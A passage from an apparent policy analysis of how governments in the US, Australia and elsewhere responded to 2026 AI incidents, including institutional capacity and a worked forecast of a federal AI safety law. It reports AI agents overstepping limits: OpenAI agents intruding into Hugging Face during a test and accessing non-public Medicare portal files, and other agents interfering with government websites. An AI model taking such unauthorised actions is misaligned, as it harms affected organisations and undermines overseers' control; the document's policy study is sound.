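| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, disclosed about 21 July | White House | Accord, 29 September | 1 |
| | Congress | Several bills and a Senate inquiry | 0, because none became law |
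| | California | Two laws on AI auditors and an executive order | 3, unchanged |
| | European Union | First formal requests for information | 4, unchanged |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent, announced 24 September | Australia | Taskforce, review and a promise of mandatory rules | No binding duty yet, 3 promised |

Mythos harmed nobody in this period, so it counts as a focusing event only because it revealed possible harm. Its preview prompted days of round-the-clock calls in the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The strongest federal action of the year followed, probably because the Commerce Department could use existing powers without asking Congress.

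### Checking dates before assigning causes

Several of these measures were under way before the incident that seems to have prompted them. The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but its sponsors had published a draft on 4 June. Illinois's governor signed that state's audit law on 6 July, before the intrusion. The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August because the AI Act had set that date in 2024. California legislators had introduced both audit bills in early 2025. White House staff had also spent months negotiating the June order before Trump dropped the first version in May. Mythos may have added urgency to that work without starting it.

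Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The agency announced it after the accord, following a summer of incidents, which makes it look like a response to those incidents. The disclosure may have widened the investigation but cannot have started it.

The AI Kill Switch Act is more likely to be a response to the intrusion. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the intrusion when they introduced it on 23 July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that a company ignoring a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors also cited the export controls on Anthropic's models, which suggests that they had been working on the idea for more than two days. They probably timed the announcement in response to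 the intrusion.

Moran had already introduced a separate bill in June that would make developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). In Kingdon's terms, the bill was a ready proposal that matched the problem the summer's incidents exposed.

### The Australian response

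Australia is the clearest case of a government changing its position after an AI incident. In 2024, a Senate committee had called for a dedicated AI law that would class general-purpose models as high-risk (TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). The government preferred to build on existing laws. Digital Rights Watch complained in its *Media Release* (2025) that the national AI plan of December 2025 had "no guardrails".

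On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files in a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Documents tabled in parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
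| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister described the breach as "low impact" and without regulatory implications. Albanese first responded publicly with a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Altman had declined to appear at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised there and supported mandatory reporting of breaches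 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a regulator able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

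The incident probably caused much of this change, since ministers went from a "low impact" briefing to promising a regulator in 53 days, with no election or change of government in between. It did not cause all of it, because Albanese's government had created an Office of AI to oversee national standards in July, two months before it heard about the breach (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026).

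The promises are also not yet law. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the published review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the national standards are due by the end of 2026. Whether they include a reporting deadline will be an early test of the promises.

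### Why Washington produced an accord

Congress had a visible problem and many proposals that autumn. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September, calling the company "reckless" for continuing tests after it detected rogue behaviour (Reuters, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). Six days later, he and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed criminal as well as civil liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Lieu, Moran, Trahan and Obernolte had bills too, and the Senate majority leader was negotiating another.

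Having so many competing texts may have made it harder to pass any of them, as happens with gun laws. Politics was a bigger obstacle. Eisenhower asked Congress for the aviation act, but Trump responded to September's calls for stricter control by warning voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". Members of Congress were also about two months from an election. An accord needed agreement only from Trump and the companies that chose to sign, so the White House could announce one within weeks.

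Albanese faced fewer obstacles. His Labor party controls the lower house, although it needs votes from other parties in the Senate. Australia also has no leading frontier developer that a new rule might slow, so the argument about losing a race to China is weaker there.

### Whether the harm was too small, too technical or too quickly contained

The AI incidents killed nobody, whereas the disasters that led to the drug and aviation laws killed or injured many people. That difference may explain why neither Congress nor Australia's parliament had passed a law in response by early December 2026. It does not explain well why the US and Australian governments responded differently, because Australia promised mandatory rules after an incident that its own ministers called minor.

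There is better evidence that the Hugging Face intrusion was too technical. Most voters have never used the platform, while Medicare is one of Australia's most trusted institutions. Albanese could also explain the Medicare breach in a sentence, saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". In Washington, a researcher's resignation did more than an intrusion to prompt the bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's sources, who said the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon largely motivated the bill.

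Coxon's resignation fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the danger Coxon warned about was not confined to a particular place or group. Kingdon's broader definition includes a symbol that catches on, and the resignation fits that well. It might have attracted little notice without the earlier incidents.

Quick containment is a weaker explanation for the lack of a federal law than it seems. A collision between two aircraft is over in seconds, yet Congress acted after those of 1958 because collisions kept happening. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The events of 2026 may resemble the Grand Canyon collision, which led to no law until further crashes followed, so 90 days without a federal law does not show that the incidents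 have had their full effect.

### Whether pauses and disclosures relieve the pressure

Companies' own responses can make a law seem less urgent. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI apologised, reviewed past tests and slowed some of its work, and the leading developers promised outside evaluators. Trump told reporters after the accord that he was "seeing tremendous self-policing". Sarah Myers West of AI Now told the Associated Press that self-regulation has consistently failed to keep companies in order. If she is right, pauses could lead Congress to miss a chance to pass something stronger.

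It is hard to show that the companies' pauses affected policy on binding rules. Trump opposed such rules before the companies paused anything, so their promises mainly helped him justify his position. OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national regulation in September, including incident reports and independent assessments. The pauses may have had more influence on undecided legislators, but no public account of the Senate talks mentions this.

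Disclosure has created pressure as well as relieving it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. An air crash is obvious to the public, but the public may learn of an AI incident only if the developer looks for it and reports it. This gives companies unusual control over whether a focusing event happens.

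Officials can also hold back news. According to the tabled messages, the security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had interfered with government websites, the White House told the Associated Press that notification was "not optional", although no federal statute on frontier developers requires it.

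A government that punishes every disclosed incident may hear about fewer of them. Australia's plan is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time. Whether that works will depend on the penalty for not reporting and on whether officials can find unreported incidents.

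## Expertise, staff and legal powers inside government

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI wrote to it. To find such incidents themselves, officials need staff who can test AI models, access to those models, and the legal power to demand records. Several governments have given this work to an AI institute, a public body that tests AI models. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

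### Four measures of capacity

| Measure | US CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | Few, with no permanent director | More than 100 in 2025 | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Access before release | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Voluntary, and interrupted in autumn 2026 | Can demand it since August 2026 |
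| Legal powers | None of its own | None | Can demand documents, order changes, restrict sales and impose fines |

The British budget is an estimate from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which reports that the American centre, CAISI, gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million on Alex Bores's primary campaign, 1.5 times CAISI's annual budget.

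Budgets and staff counts can both mislead. A budget should include only money that legislators have already provided. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A later spending bill would still have to provide the money. A staff count should include only people who can design and run tests. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy.

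Access to AI models is less useful if a developer can refuse it or if officials get too little time. Companies also need to know what they are agreeing to. On 4 August the Trump administration told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a fear that other firms would not take part because they knew too little about the framework.

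CAISI is only one source of the US government's AI expertise. The National Security Agency and the CIA have taken part in some of the White House's evaluations, according to Hindustan Times. Their AI budgets and staff numbers are secret, so the table understates American capacity by an unknown amount.

### Who controls the American centre

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

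In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, AP described the arrangement as informal.

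Critics told AP that the White House might alter or tone down findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Cairncross has often pushed for more scrutiny of AI, so the move could strengthen the centre while he is in his post, but the centre would then depend on one official's views. Publishing a report that embarrasses a company close to the president would be a better sign of the centre's independence.

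### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

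The White House has released few details about the Force, and reports of its launch do not give its staff size or budget. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have, or whether it would cover safety standards and model reviews (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

The Force's main known task is to write a report within 120 days, which would be due on 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October. The Force will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend stronger responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report on the Force's charter. The charter also reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies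 to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. If Congress or an agency imposed that duty, the United States would reach step 3 of the scale.

Existing authorities may allow the government to do more than the phrase suggests. Ferguson's agency can already order companies to hand over information. The Justice Department's new task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions, and Bracewell describes it as the department's contact with the Force. Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, and a president could try that again if Congress keeps the law in effect. The Force has brought together officials with legal powers, but there is little sign so far that it has the technical staff to tell them when to act.

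### How dependence on companies develops

AI officials cannot buy and test an unreleased model the way road safety officials can buy a car, crash it and publish the results. The developer decides which version they see, for how long and with what documentation. Officials without tests of their own also have to ask the developer which dangers to look for and which results should alarm them. When they write a rule, they are likely to borrow the developer's definitions, because no others are ready.

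In a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty (*The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry*, 2017), policy moves closer to what firms want as an industry becomes more complex, because regulators can't predict a rule's effects without knowledge that the firms hold. Legislators then have to choose between rules that suit the industry and letting it regulate itself. This kind of dependence could lead to weak rules even if no company lobbied for them.

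The White House aides who learned about AI from people in the industry would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had told them less about Mythos.

In 1972 Congress created its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study the likely effects of new technologies and set out policy options. The office had a budget of about $20 million a year when the new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. Supporters of the closure saw it as a way to save money and said members could get advice elsewhere, for example from the National Academies of Sciences. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. The House tried to do so in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

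In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber argues that the Office of Technology Assessment stayed neutral because it had to serve both parties and many committees, any of which could turn against it. Experts who answer to a president have less reason to stay neutral, because they have only one person to please. That supports the critics' worry about moving CAISI's officials to the White House.

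### What companies put in writing

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. Companies could use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. The researchers kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing short ones, copies from mass campaigns and files they could not analyse. They used a language model to identify the sources each commenter cited, and tested its accuracy on 101 documents they had marked up by hand.

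Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association about seven, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and government documents far more often than businesses did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

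Commenters of every kind cited their own organisation's work. About 5% of the organisations in this part of the analysis, 38 in all, made 55% of these self-citations. Of the 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. A few well-staffed organisations can therefore supply much of the evidence in the record, and they need not be companies.

This study is good evidence that companies don't dominate the written record with research. It is much weaker evidence that officials don't depend on companies, because the most valuable information about a frontier model is often unpublished. A developer could cite no research and still be the only source of information on how its model behaved in internal tests. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether comments changed any rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references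 to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### What senators heard

Companies may have more influence in person. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of the testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared:

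- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies building AI advance American values, so strict rules would help China.

In the best example, Sam Altman said at the first hearing that future AI systems might help cure cancer but that current ones couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

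Other examples don't show senators learning from companies. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally that the AI genie is "out of the bottle" with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third, so Booker can't have got the idea from Dally's testimony, and both may have been using a cliché.

The witness list is also less one-sided than Leach suggests. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight solely in the technology industry and three partly in it. One of those three is Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause in AI development. Leach also did the coding alone, so no second reader checked whether a passage fitted a theme.

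In September 2023, after the first hearings, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models, which would be step 5 of the scale. Congress didn't adopt the proposal, but it counts against the idea that industry had talked senators out of strict rules. Altman had suggested licensing in May, so the proposal may still reflect some industry influence, though not towards light regulation.

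### Whether capacity leads to strong action

So far, the governments with the most expertise do not have the strictest rules, which suggests that technical capacity does not make strong action much more likely.

| Government | Capacity when it decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The best-funded institute of the three compared above | No frontier AI law |
| European Union | No AI Office until after negotiators had agreed the AI Act | Step 4 |
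| California | No testing institute, but a panel of outside experts | Step 3 |
| Illinois | No testing institute; private auditors will do the checking | Step 3 from 2028 |
| United States | CAISSI, with $10 million a year | Step 1, and a single act at step 4 |

These cases show that a legislature can pass a strong law without first building an institute. They can't show that expertise discourages laws, because there are few of them and Britain and the EU differ in many other ways, including when they started and how easily a government can drop a plan.

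An institute could also reduce pressure for a law, because ministers can offer voluntary testing instead, as Rishi Sunak did. But it gives supporters of a law something specific to propose, such as Labour's short bill on model testing. That bill stalled over concerns about investment and relations with Washington, which more testers would not have resolved.

### Where capacity matters more

Capacity probably matters more once a law is in force, though how much depends on the duty being enforced. Almost any official can check whether a company has published a document, such as the training-data summaries that the EU AI Office has asked about. Showing that a developer's safety tests were inadequate takes far more expertise. A regulator must choose the right tests, run them on the right version of the model and defend the results against the company's own scientists. The AI Office's evaluation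 unit is so small that it can probably do this for only a few models at a time.

The US Commerce Secretary would face the same problem with the emergency orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, because justifying an order would require evidence about the model. CAISI is the obvious source of that evidence within the Commerce Department. The bill's licensed verification organisations would partly make up for the centre's small size, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice if one of them was too lenient.

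State laws have a similar weakness. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The office can record a report and pass it on, but judging whether the company has explained the incident correctly takes different expertise. Forecasters can look for technical hires or contracts with outside testers as signs that a state will enforce its law.

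An institute with no power over companies can still supply evidence to people who have that power. Andy Burnham used the British institute's November letter this way when he proposed his international compact. He might have proposed something similar anyway, but with the letter he could cite his own government's scientists instead of a company or campaign group.

CAISI can't help Congress in this way while it keeps its findings private. Its unpublished results may still influence the White House, but only a few officials there would know what they showed. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. If Congress provides the money, requiring the centre to publish its test results would let legislators and state officials see them too.

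## Estimating the chance of a federal AI safety law: a worked example

A forecaster can combine the evidence on votes, opinion, money, rivalry, incidents and expertise into one probability, but only for a question that events will settle. The example here, asked on 4 December 2026, is whether the United States will enact a law by 31 December 2027 that requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits or meet a stronger requirement.

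### Fixing the question

Two people with the same view of Congress will give different answers if they disagree about what counts. These rules settle most cases:

- A law counts from the day it is enacted, even if its duties start later.
- "Something stronger" means step 4 or 5 of the scale, such as a power to stop a release or a licensing system.
- A law that requires only incident reports does not count, although it reaches step 3.
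- Executive orders, pledges, chip export limits and money for testing do not count.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which closed at the end of 2025, had similar rules. It covered only binding requirements specific to AI and excluded executive orders, funding and study committees.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three proposals would clearly settle the question as "yes". Representative Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act relies on outside verification organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. The first rule matters because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18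 months after enactment.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a harder case. It would count because it would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began inside a test of an unreleased model. A question can therefore resolve "yes" on a law that would not have covered that breach.

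### Base rates

A base rate is how often similar things have happened before. No comparison group fits this question well.

| Comparison group | Enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| State AI bills on all subjects, 2025 | 131 of 1,134 | 12% |
| All bills in Congress, 2023–2024 | 274 of more than 16,000 | Under 2% |
| Bills that presidents vetoed and returned to Congress, 1789 to January 2025 | 112 overridden of about 1,500 | 7% |
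| Years since 2023 with a federal law of this kind | 0 of 4 | 17% by Laplace's rule |

The state figure is a count by the trade group CCIA, reported by Broadband Breakfast. It covers deepfakes, hiring, chatbots and much else, and few of the 131 laws resemble a frontier audit law. Tam's *United States* describes the frontier laws of four states, and only the Illinois law includes annual independent audits. State bills also usually face no filibuster.

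Most bills in Congress are never meant to pass, so the passage rate for all bills underestimates the chances of one that leaders support. Too few federal AI bills have passed to give a good rate for them alone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, but it governs what people publish, and the RAND question did not count it as regulation of AI systems.

Only one of several bills has to pass to produce a federal AI safety law, so the chance of a law can also be higher than the rate for a single bill. Suppose ten bills each have a 2% chance. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 18%. If they all depended on the same few senators and the same president, it would be close to 2%. Rival AI bills are much closer to the second case.

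The last row avoids this problem by counting years instead of bills. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a success as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), here 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. The rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which tends to overestimate the chance of rare events. It also assumes that 2027 will be like the years before it, which a Democratic Congress makes doubtful.

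The estimate also depends on the deadline. Of the 274 laws Congress enacted in 2023–2024, only 34 were enacted in 2023. The new Congress sits until January 2029, so a forecast for its whole term should be much higher than one for 2027 alone.

### The chain for a standalone bill

A standalone AI bill must pass the House, then the Senate, and then avoid a presidential veto or have Congress override it. Each probability below assumes the bill has cleared the earlier stages. The numbers are the author's illustrations, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

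| Stage, by 31 December 2027 | Author's illustration |
|---|---|
| The House passes a qualifying bill | 60% |
| The Senate passes the same text | 30% |
| The bill becomes law by signature, without signature or by override | 40% |
| All three | 7% |

In the House, Democrats can lose dozens of their own members' votes and still pass a bill. Ted Lieu, who wants minimum federal standards that include audits, joins their leadership in January. The estimate for the House is no higher than 60% because committees are competing for control of AI policy and the cost of living comes first on the agenda. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and demands for documents before legislation, and notes that Democrats disagree over licensing, liability and taxation.

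At least four Republican senators must vote to end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 votes "probably possible" and names three Republican senators who have pushed for action, one fewer than needed: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would count as a federal AI safety law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to go through a federal evaluation programme before deployment. The SAFE AI Act also has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, but she sits in the House.

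Passing one chamber is also a poor predictor of passing the other. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency markets bill, passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, but senators were still negotiating it 14 months later (Frances, 2026, *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*). By 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave it a 5% chance of becoming law (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%*). A college sports bill passed the Senate by 77 to 22, but Kalshi traders gave it only about an even chance of becoming law that year (Sports Illustrated, *Protect College Sports Bill Not Expected to Get Through House on Kalshi*). Both bills had the support of a well-funded industry, which an audit law may not have.

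**The president.** The estimated chance that Trump signs the bill, or lets it become law unsigned, is 35%, even though he opposes binding rules. A bill that has won over several Republican senators probably contains something he wants, such as limits on state laws or protections for children. Popularity alone would not be enough. The Daily Beast's *Trump Faces Fresh Humiliation as Key Policy Slips* reports that in June he called off the signing of a popular bipartisan housing bill, saying he would not enact it until Congress passed his voting bill.

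There is a 65% chance that he vetoes the bill. Congress has overridden 7% of vetoes since 1789, on bills of every kind, which adds about 5 points and brings the total to 40%. An AI bill might do better than that rate, because Democrats would start with 56 of the 67 Senate votes they need, or worse, because Republicans who vote for a bill do not always vote to override their own president. The chance for the whole chain is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40, or about 7%.

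### The must-pass route

The second route is to attach a safety law to a must-pass bill, but the defence bill now before Congress is unlikely to include one. Negotiators have agreed to add chip measures, but the Kill Switch Act, which Lieu wants passed before January, is still in committee. Next year's defence bill, which Democratic chairs will help to write, offers a better chance.

As an illustration, suppose the standalone bill has failed. A qualifying measure then has an 8% chance of getting into the final text of a must-pass bill, and that bill has a 75% chance of becoming law by the deadline, so the chance of a qualifying law by this route is 6%. The 8% is low because the White House and Senate Republicans can still insist on removing the measure, and because the chip limits got this far only with backing from leaders of both parties.

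The 75% allows for a veto or a delay. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, so even a president who dislikes a defence bill may not be able to stop it. But the Senate voted on 1 January 2021, which would have been a day too late for a question with a deadline of 31 December.

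Adding the two routes gives 7% + (93% × 6%), or about 13%.

The two routes are not independent, because the same senators and the same president decide both. If they have rejected a standalone bill, they are less likely to accept its text inside another one. If they would have accepted the standalone bill, they would almost certainly (say 90%) have accepted it as an attachment too. Across both cases, before the standalone bill's outcome is known, the must-pass route has about a 12% chance. Combining that with the standalone bill's 7% as if the two were independent would give 18%, which is five points too high.

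### What moves the estimate most

More pessimistic estimates for each stage (45%, 20%, 25%, and 3% for the must-pass route) give a 5% chance, and more optimistic ones (75%, 45%, 55%, and 12%) give 28%. The 13% estimate is best quoted with that range.

Senate passage is the least likely step. The overall chance of a law would rise to 17% if House passage were certain, to 23% if the president's signature were certain, and to 29% if Senate passage were certain.

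Real events usually affect several stages at once, so the table changes one circumstance at a time and adjusts every stage it would affect. These numbers are also illustrative and chosen by the author.

| Circumstance | House | Senate | Becomes law | Must-pass route, if the bill fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 60% | 30% | 40% | 6% | 13% |
| Trump comes out for compulsory audits | 70% | 60% | 95% | 25% | 55% |
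| A grave AI incident in early 2027 | 85% | 60% | 60% | 15% | 41% |
| The largest developers accept a federal floor | 65% | 45% | 50% | 10% | 23% |
| The coalition for a law splits | 35% | 20% | 40% | 4% | 7% |

Trump changing his mind matters most because it would remove the veto and free Republican senators to vote for a bill. Even then, a law would be far from certain, because a year is a short time for Congress to agree on a text.

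A grave incident, such as an AI-led attack that killed people, would also make a law more likely. It scores lower because Trump could respond with an order or another accord, as he has before, and because a law might come too late. Two months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut". An incident in the autumn of 2027 could lead to a law in 2028, after the deadline for this estimate.

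Industry's acceptance of a floor would make a yes vote safer for some Republicans, but it might not prevent a veto. Trump's objection to binding rules is partly his own, and a single executive could still urge him to veto the bill.

A split coalition hurts a bill's chances most in the House, where Democrats would otherwise need no Republican votes. In June, Democrats rejected the first draft of the audit bill within hours of its release, Tech Times reported. The current bills avoid the dispute over state laws that divided them from that draft's supporters, but Democrats could still split over whether to back audits, licensing or a ban.

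The starting estimate already allows for all these possibilities, so adding them on top would count them twice. If Trump has a 10% chance of changing his mind, that case accounts for 5.5 of the estimate's 13 percentage points. The chance of a law if he does not change his mind is then about 8%, and a forecaster who became sure he would not should lower the estimate to that figure.

Which laws count can affect the estimate as much as a change in the politics. Wiblin sees signs of possible supermajorities for incident reporting. If a law requiring only incident reports counted, plausible values (70%, 40%, 50% and 10%) would raise the estimate from 13% to 23%.

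### Published forecasts

Several forecasting sites have asked related questions. Metaculus combines probabilities that people submit. Manifold and Polymarket are markets, the first using play money and the second real money, so the price of a "yes" share can be read as a probability.

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* copies that question and its rules, which require a new duty based on a model's general capability. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* covers only statutes but accepts many kinds, including any law that requires human oversight of an AI system. Metaculus (2025) listed a longer-term question about safety checks by the end of Trump's term, and Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model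 reporting* (2025) showed the same question some weeks later.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | End of 2025 | 1% (did not happen) | A binding AI statute before 2026 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | 35% | A law, regulation or order mandating safety checks before 20 January 2029 |
| Metaculus | 3 November 2025 | 25% | The same |
| Manifold | 9 May 2026 | 26% | A statute or order with a new safety duty in 2026 |
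| Polymarket | 14 May 2026 | 28% | One of several kinds of AI statute in 2026 |
| Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 9% | The same |
| Metaculus | 26 July 2026 | 21% | The same as Manifold |

All of these forecasts predate the Democratic landslide, and none covers audits. The Metaculus and Manifold figures should be higher than a forecast for statutes alone because they include executive orders, which need no votes in Congress. Polymarket's 9% covered seven months of a Republican Congress. These numbers are compatible with an estimate of 13% for the thirteen months to the end of 2027, most of them under a Democratic Congress. They support it only weakly, though, because they are for less demanding outcomes under a different Congress.

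Polymarket's price needs particular caution. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reported a price of 13% on 30 May, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* recorded the 9% four days later. Between 14 May and 3 June, the price fell 19 points while total trading rose by only about $1,300, from $98,173 to $99,437. Trump cancelled his order on reviewing frontier models in that period, which may explain some of the drop, but so little trading could also reflect the views of one or two people.

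Betting is often concentrated in a few accounts, even in busier markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 1% of accounts accounted for 68% of Polymarket's midterm betting.

People who follow Congress closely have offered judgements but no probabilities. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because states had passed laws and the public was paying attention. National Law Review gives better odds to legislation on children's online safety and chip controls, and warns that many other proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. These views are compatible, because the chance of a federal AI safety law could have risen and still be small.

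### Scoring the forecast

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. Lower scores are better. Some sites also add the squared error on the "no" side, which doubles every score.

| Forecast | Score if no law passes | Score if a law passes |
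|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 13% | 0.0169 | 0.7569 |
| 28% | 0.0784 | 0.5184 |
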